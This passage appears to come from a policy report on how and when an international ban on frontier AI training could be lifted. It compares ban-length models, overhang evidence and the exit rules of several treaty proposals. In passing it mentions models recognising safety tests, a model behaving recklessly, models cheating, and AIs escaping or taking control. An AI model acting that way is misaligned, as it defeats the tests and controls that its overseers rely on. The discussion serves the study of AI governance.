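| 0.1 | 23 years | 1% | 33 | 26 years |
| 0.05 | 32 years | 2% | 52 | 42 years |
| 0.01 | 0 years | 10% | 100 | 139 years |

Fast research removes most of the risk within a few years, and the best ban gets longer as research slows because the same reduction takes more time. Without discounting, the best length peaks at about 37 years, when the research rate r is roughly 0.027. At lower rates, each year of research reduces the risk so little that it is better to end the ban sooner. At r = 0.01, a year of research reduces the expected loss by 1, which equals the loss from keeping the ban for that year.

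With discounting, however, the best ban length at r = 0.01 rises from zero to 139 years. The total loss from a permanent ban is then 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33, a third of the loss from lifting the ban now. Without discounting, the loss from a permanent ban is infinite, so it can never be the best option under the simple formula. The zero in the table is therefore a weak argument for lifting the ban. If research is making almost no progress, the choice may be between accepting the risk now and giving up the technology for a very long time.

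The model also leaves out rivals who might break the ban. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody does so and trains an AI system without using the safety research, so that the risk is still 10 per cent. At r = 0.1, the best length for the ban without discounting falls from 23 years to 14. The yearly cost may also rise, because uncertainty about the rules can discourage related work. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability.

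People who agree about the risk can still disagree about L. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), counts only people alive now and assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. About one person in 40 dies during each year of delay and misses this gain, so the average person loses about 34 years of life for each year of delay. In the simple model, L is then only about 41 times b. A 10 per cent risk that fell at r = 0.1 would not justify any delay, but a 50 per cent risk would justify about seven years.

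In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work, but acknowledges that counting them can justify very long delays.

### Whether safety research needs new frontier models

Bostrom thinks that progress in AI safety depends largely on how close researchers are to having the system they want to make safe. Until a superintelligence is almost ready, they can study only its weaker predecessors and guess which methods will still work. Once they have the system, they can run it under restrictions, look for faults and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall" and expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. On these assumptions, it is often best to develop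 the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

Other researchers hope that AI could do ten years of human safety research in one year. Scher and colleagues reply that solving the hardest problems may take a model so capable that it is too dangerous to use. They also doubt that results from one generation of models will hold for the next. Researchers can keep correcting their methods while AI systems are too weak to take control, but those methods then have to work the first time they are used on a system that could take control. Scher and colleagues think that automating the research might work if the developer were careful enough, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

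Neither side can measure r. Bostrom's stages are assumptions, and nobody has tested how well safety methods carry over to a superintelligence. The recombinant DNA pause lends Bostrom some support, because the evidence that justified looser rules came from experiments under containment. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 supports both sides. The company discovered how recklessly the model could behave only after training it, but investigators then learned a great deal by replaying the incidents and questioning copies of the model, which they could have done during a ban on training.

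Researchers could probably make real progress for some years by studying existing models, since developers still cannot reliably stop them from cheating or giving harmful answers. But r is much less likely to stay constant for decades, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first, and the remaining ones might concern abilities that no existing model has.

Funding would matter too. Jones estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be justified in most of the scenarios considered. AI companies employ many of the researchers who do this work, so a ban that cut the companies' income could lower r unless governments replaced the funding.

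### Whether the end of a ban would be more abrupt

If chips and training methods keep improving during a ban, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, leaving people less time to learn from models of intermediate ability. This is the "overhang" argument against a pause. In the simple model, an overhang offsets some of the safety progress. If research lowers the risk by about 10 per cent a year and accumulated hardware raises it by about 5 per cent, r in the formula is roughly 0.05 instead of 0.1.

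Estimates of the leap vary widely. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* suggested that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computation after a three-year pause. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much each year, as in the estimate used earlier for MIRI's limits, it would buy only 2.2 times as much after three years. But if methods also improved threefold each year, the combined gain would be equivalent to about 59 times as much computation, so an overhang would come mostly from research that continued during the ban.

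More computation might not produce better models immediately. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether developers would catch up after a pause to where they would have been without it, or continue at the old pace from where they stopped. It considers how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had used the same amount of computation in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, developers need time to learn how to use large machines, and a pause mostly delays them.

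Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one that showed faster growth after a pause with an outside cause. The land speed record largely stopped improving in 1939 because of the war, then rose rapidly in 1963 with a jet-powered car. Even then, it did not return to its old trend. Heninger suggests that governments rarely lift bans completely, that investors and talented people leave a banned field, and that chipmakers would invest less if they lost AI customers.

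This is useful evidence that pauses do not normally lead to a leap. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a ban ends all at once, because few bans have. If overhangs are rare because temporary bans tend to become permanent, supporters of a short pause have a different problem, which is that their pause may become permanent too.

A ban's design would also affect how quickly developers could resume. Very large data centres take two to five years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. But MIRI's draft lets existing data centres keep running, so developers would not have to start from nothing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break the agreement quickly if the chips remained, but might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips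 and the factories that make them.

The overhang argument also assumes that people learn something from weaker models that still applies to dangerous ones, as *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) points out. The disagreement about safety research is over the same assumption. Anyone who thinks people learn little from weaker models has less reason to worry about skipping them.

### Starting a ban without knowing r

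A government could use the first years of a ban to find out how fast research progresses. In the simple model without discounting, suppose r is either 0 or 0.5. If r is 0, a two-year trial wastes 2. If r is 0.5, the government continues the ban for about six more years, and the whole ban saves about 90 compared with no ban. The trial is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of fast progress is only about 2 per cent. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument applied to learning r.

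The loss from the trial exceeds 2 if the government is unwilling to end it. The Swiss parliament, for example, extended a five-year moratorium five times. The government also has to recognise progress, which is hard without a trusted measure of the risk. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes each safety test nine times out of ten, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes eight times out of ten. A few test results would barely be enough to distinguish the two. Researchers could test their methods by trying to predict the faults of new models small enough for the ban to allow, but success would not show whether the methods worked on larger ones.

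## Rules for lifting an AI training ban

Governments that banned frontier AI training would have to agree on who could lift the ban, on what evidence, and what would happen if they disagreed. People who propose such bans have put far more work into the restrictions than into how to lift them. Four proposals are detailed enough to compare: the Statement on Superintelligence, MIRI's draft agreement, a treaty that would pause individual models, and a five-year plan by Finke, the only one of the four that is mainly about how a ban should end.

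### Consensus and buy-in

The Statement requires scientific consensus and public buy-in before governments lift the prohibition, but it does not commit them to lifting it once both exist.

The consensus must be that superintelligence "will be done safely", which is a stricter condition than "can be done safely". Even if researchers agreed on a training method that reliably produced a controllable system, they would still have to predict that every company would use it when a cheaper method was available. Computer scientists have no special skill at predicting what companies and regulators will do.

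Hardin's press release launching the Statement names nobody to judge whether a consensus exists. Governments could use a survey. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments could repeat that survey and declare a consensus when fewer than, say, 5 per cent gave that answer. But somebody would have to choose whom to ask. Many AI researchers work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, and after ten years without frontier training, many of the others might be people who had entered the field because they feared AI. A standing panel could weigh the evidence instead, but governments would then argue about who sat on it.

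In a Future of Life Institute poll of Americans, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. This is good evidence that Americans support the first condition, scientific agreement. It also suggests that the second, public buy-in, might follow from the first, since these people say they are waiting for scientists to agree. The poll did not cover other countries, whose citizens would face the same risk. A referendum would give a clearer answer than a poll, as it did on GM crops in Switzerland, but most governments would probably not hold one.

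### Whether this amounts to a permanent ban

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, records the argument that followed. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, called the Statement counterproductive. He said he would have kept quiet if it had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition "until proven safe" worried him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it.

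Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. But Ball's position makes some sense. A flat ban on a distant product can leave today's work alone, whereas a duty to prove safety gives regulators a reason to demand proof about anything that might lead to the product. Ball also expected that enforcement would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology since fire had met such criteria, and thought the Statement looked like an excuse to stop AI "more or less forever".

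Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied to Ball that campaigners had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander likewise defended stating a shared aim before working out the plans. Mowshowitz concedes that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the aim should be reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

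These replies answer the complaint that the Statement is vague better than they answer the complaint that it is permanent. Opponents of child labour needed no exit condition because they did not want child labour back. The history of recombinant DNA is a better guide to whether a ban that waits for a consensus must last forever. Within a few years, most biologists agreed that work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. But they reached that agreement by running experiments under containment, which the Statement does not provide for. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as covering only systems that might plausibly be superintelligent, which would let researchers keep learning from weaker models. If governments stopped all frontier training, a consensus would probably take much longer, and the reader's fear of a permanent ban would be more justified.

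### Two governments with a veto

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions in MIRI's draft. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve. There would have to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and would have to create a single, globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution". Leaders might also insist on solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

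The research record would have to come from models that were legal under the ban, and the drafters doubt that results from one generation of models hold for the next. The condition about a global project describes what would replace the ban. If, as Finke assumes, everyone outside the project remained under the original limits, the ban would end for only one developer.

These four conditions appear in the drafters' discussion, not in the articles that states would sign. The articles give the agreement unlimited duration and let an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, amend it by consensus. Legally, then, the ban would end when Washington and Beijing agreed to end it, for whatever reason. They could lift it after a year even if there had been no progress in safety, and either could block lifting it even after every scientist was satisfied. All member states could attend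 a review conference every three years, but only the Council could change the text.

Tightening the limits also depends on the Council. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower them at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If the Council were deadlocked, the ban would remain in force but grow less effective as training became more efficient, unless the draft's restrictions on research prevented those efficiency gains.

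The drafters think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders can end early. They also foresee a worse ending, in which leaders weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the deal and building it themselves.

Some people who would prefer slow, supervised development object that the draft has no real exit plan and would hold back the research that could provide one. Its defenders reply that officials with actual safety cases to review will judge better than anyone can today. This is a fair reason to leave the technical details until later, but it is less reassuring to a government deciding whether to sign, because its rival could prolong the ban indefinitely.

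### A treaty that specifies how a pause starts

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that lets training continue unless inspectors find a problem. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine every model above a computation threshold during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause. The pause would apply only to that model.

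The treaty has no separate condition for ending a pause. Presumably the developer would fix the problem and the institutes would reassess the model. The rule for starting a pause is also unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause begins when they "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute sees no dangerous behaviour but suspects that the model recognised the test, it has neither been convinced that the risk is acceptable nor determined that it is unacceptable. The treaty does not settle whether training should stop in this situation, which would probably arise often with today's tests.

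Other writers disagree on the same point. Scholefield and colleagues report that Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade officials that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The treaty would let institutes ask for safety cases showing that risks are below a stated number, as in the nuclear industry, where the American regulator aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate this chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data for estimating the risk of loss of control.

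The Existential Risk Observatory's treaty has a narrower scope than MIRI's draft. It leaves out mass unemployment, extreme inequality and the geopolitical effects of superintelligence. A pause could therefore end with those problems unsolved, but the institutes would have fewer questions to answer.

Companies have made similar promises about their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's commitment to pause development of certain dangerous models while it investigated "whether barriers to realizing the catastrophic outcome remain". Meta would have ended that pause based on its own investigation. The assessment gave the company half marks for its commitments to halt development, partly because they lacked detail on how it would do so.

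### How earlier treaties ended

None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed has criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Several have still ended or lost members. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended once, by up to five years. The two countries extended it, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States left in 2002, citing missile threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members still do not recognise its departure. The Washington Naval Treaty let any member end it for everybody by giving two years' notice, which Japan did.

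An AI agreement that ended when its members passed a written test would therefore be new, but this is only weak evidence that such a test would fail. The people who drafted the nuclear and biological weapons treaties did not expect those weapons to become safe, so they had no reason to describe what safety would look like.

### Seven types of condition

Finke compares seven ways to relax or end a limit on training computation. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, that some less capable states have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Finke's criteria, in order of priority, are accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition tracks whether the risk has fallen, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. Sovereignty is how much control states keep, including the freedom to leave. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt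 about when members have met it. Precedent is whether similar conditions have succeeded in earlier treaties.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition: the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit, then a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
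| Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deference: members agree on the condition later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Preparedness is the most accurate criterion, but it covers very different tests. Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. (The rule as printed in the paper would end the agreement if the agreement made extinction substantially less likely, which must be a mistake for the opposite.) Members could instead list research problems for scientists to solve, or require each government to publish a plan for coping with advanced AI.

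Some of the scores look too generous. Preparedness earns its high mark for accuracy only as a general idea, because a condition that says "the risk has fallen" is accurate by definition. Any version that officials could apply would be less accurate. The medium mark for an absence of incidents is also hard to defend. Years without accidents under a strict limit would be little evidence of what would happen once the limit was lifted, as Finke admits. An opponent of relaxation could also cause an incident on purpose. This condition is not easy to verify either, since people can dispute whether the AI or its user was to blame. One tracker counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so members would have to decide how many incidents were few enough. A smaller problem is that the text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but the table rates it as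 medium.

Finke does not add up the scores, but a rough total shows how much depends on these judgements. Count high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Preparedness then gets

(4 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 23,

ahead of an absence of incidents with 21 and the other scored options with 17 to 19. If accuracy drops by one level for both preparedness and incidents, all six scored options fall between 17 and 19, and the ranking means very little. Deference could get anything from 17 to 29, depending on the two missing scores. It is the option on which Finke's recommendation relies.

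### Five years, then an agreement or an end

Finke recommends an agreement with a first term of five years, during which members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

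The ozone treaties began with research and added restrictions later. Finke would impose the restrictions at once and have members set the exit condition later, after seeing how safety research was progressing under the limits. That is a sensible way to use the first few years, but its weakness is what happens if members fail to agree on one.

| Proposal | What would end or relax the restrictions | Who decides | If they cannot agree | Leaving early |
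|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in are both necessary | Nobody named | The ban continues | Not covered |
| MIRI's draft | A decision by the Executive Council | At first, the United States and China | The ban continues at the same limits | 12 months' notice, and the member gives up its large chip clusters |
| Treaty to pause individual models | Not specified; presumably, institutes are satisfied with the model | AI safety institutes | Unclear | Not specified |
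| Five-year plan | Conditions that a new organisation proposes | The members | The ban lapses, unless they agree to a two-year extension | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |

A default rule gives bargaining power to whoever prefers the default. Suppose one government thinks lifting the ban carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, another thinks the risk is 1 per cent, and five years of research change neither view. Under MIRI's draft, the more worried government can keep the ban by refusing to agree, if it sits on the Council, whereas Finke's plan lets the less worried one end the ban that way. Knowing this from the day it signed, the less worried government could reject every proposed condition and wait, while its companies prepared to start large training runs as soon as the term ended. Finke raises this problem for fixed time limits in general but does not solve it in the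 recommendation.

A ban that lapses has advantages. Governments sign more readily if they can see a way out, and one that feels trapped may cheat instead of leaving openly. But experts are most likely to disagree when the evidence is poor, and poor evidence is a bad reason to resume something that could cause irreversible harm. Under the Montreal Protocol, a planned halving of CFCs would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. As a similar compromise, Finke's agreement could continue in two-year terms unless such a majority voted to end it. However, the United States or China might refuse to join on those terms, and either refusal would probably cause the agreement to fail.

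### A split panel and a new data centre

Imagine a ban has been in force for almost five years. Eleven of the twenty scientists on its expert body think companies could safely resume larger training runs. Satellite pictures show that a country outside the agreement has started building a very large data centre.

Eleven out of twenty is not a broad consensus, so the prohibition would stay under the Statement. The Statement has no rules about members and outsiders, so governments would have to decide for themselves how to respond to the data centre.

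Under MIRI's draft the ban would also continue, whatever the scientists thought, because the two Council members would have to agree to change it. The draft is much more forceful about the data centre, since it bars outsiders from operating large clusters of AI chips. Members would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If there were credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizure of the chips and military strikes. The Council would review each action. But from above, a data centre that will run existing models for customers looks much like one that will train a new model, so governments could have to guess the owner's plans when deciding whether to bomb it.

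A member that preferred to leave and compete with the outsider would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. The draft offers the outsider a peaceful alternative, since a country that joins may keep its data centre if it accepts inspection.

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no general ban to lift. Companies in member states would continue to train models that satisfied the institutes, but the rule for starting a pause does not cover a disagreement between institutes over a model. Countries that did not join would not be bound. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, and they see trade and a share of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives to join. They do not say what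 members should do about a country that declines.

Under Finke's proposal, members would have to choose between extending the ban for two years and letting it lapse. Any member could also call an outsider's data centre an extraordinary event and give four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, while the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one, which would use as much power as a city, would take 12 months. If the outsider needs 12 months and a member gives notice on the first day of construction, the member can start training eight months before the site opens. If the outsider needs only four months and nobody detects the site for two months, the member can start training two months after it opens. Even then, the member would have its existing data centres and a large lead in experience.

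Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. Such short notice protects a member against surprise but makes the agreement fragile. If the United States left because of a half-built data centre in a much weaker country, China would have a strong reason to follow, and the ban would end for everyone. In the fifth year, a government that wanted to leave could cite the data centre and refuse the extension instead of withdrawing.

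I would put these dangers down to the outsider more than to the drafting.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. MIRI's drafters mention stronger ways to keep members from leaving, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them, or switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. Neither would affect an outsider that already had ordinary chips.

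### What an AI agreement could borrow

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), by one of MIRI's drafters, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent but warns against relying on it too heavily. The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was valued at $4 trillion. Comparing a market's size with a company's valuation exaggerates the gap, but a ban on AI training would still face much richer opponents. Scher also thinks a government that believed the warnings about superintelligence would have less reason to cheat, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten its owner too, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage.

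Makers of CFC inhalers had to look for a substitute to keep their exemption. An AI agreement could likewise let companies run existing models only if they paid for safety research and shared the results. Without a duty like this, the ban could end up like California's on nuclear plants, which can't be lifted without evidence that nobody in the state can produce. But inhaler companies could develop and test a new inhaler while the CFC ban was in force, whereas AI companies might need to train a forbidden model to find out whether their safety methods work on it. They would also profit from a favourable result, so somebody else would have to check it.

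Regular reviews let the ozone treaty's members tighten their limits as engineers found substitutes. MIRI's draft schedules a review every three years, which is slow for AI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold between reviews. Miotti and Wasil propose meeting at least once a year, and other researchers have suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to Scholefield and colleagues. But meeting more often would not give AI reviewers a measurement like the ozone reviewers' calculations of how much damage a chemical did. Without one, an AI review might resemble the Swiss parliament's debates on GM crops, in which members extended the ban every few years without agreeing on what would end it.

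Exemptions that expire are easier to carry over to AI. Each exception under MIRI's draft could come with a fixed amount of computation and an end date. But unlike CFCs, which a company uses up, a trained model would remain after the exemption expired, and the company could run or copy it as often as it liked. The agreement would therefore have to control the model as well as the training run.

Governments could also relax the limit in steps, as NIH did with recombinant DNA and as Finke envisages. For example, they could raise it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in four yearly steps, multiplying it by about 3.2 each time. Before each step, researchers would predict how the next models would misbehave, and governments would raise the limit only if the researchers' last predictions had been right. If training also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 9.5-fold with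 each step, and about 8,100-fold over all four instead of 100-fold. To keep that growth to 3.2-fold a year, governments could raise the limit by only about 5 per cent a year.

Lifting the ban in small steps would give researchers a chance to notice problems early. NIH began with a weakened bacterium and could restore a rule if an experiment went badly. But nobody knows which step in AI training would produce a model that could escape control, and restoring the old limit after a model escaped would not bring it back under control.

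### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent government initiative so far leaves these questions open. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

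As announced, the Compact would not ban training, so it needs no condition for resuming it. The principle of human control has no condition for ending it either, and is presumably meant to be permanent. The Compact's closest precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which also set no binding limits. Independent checks could give safety institutes some of the access that the treaty to pause individual models would require. Shared incident reports would help researchers test their predictions about new models, if governments first agreed on what counts as an incident and who must report it.
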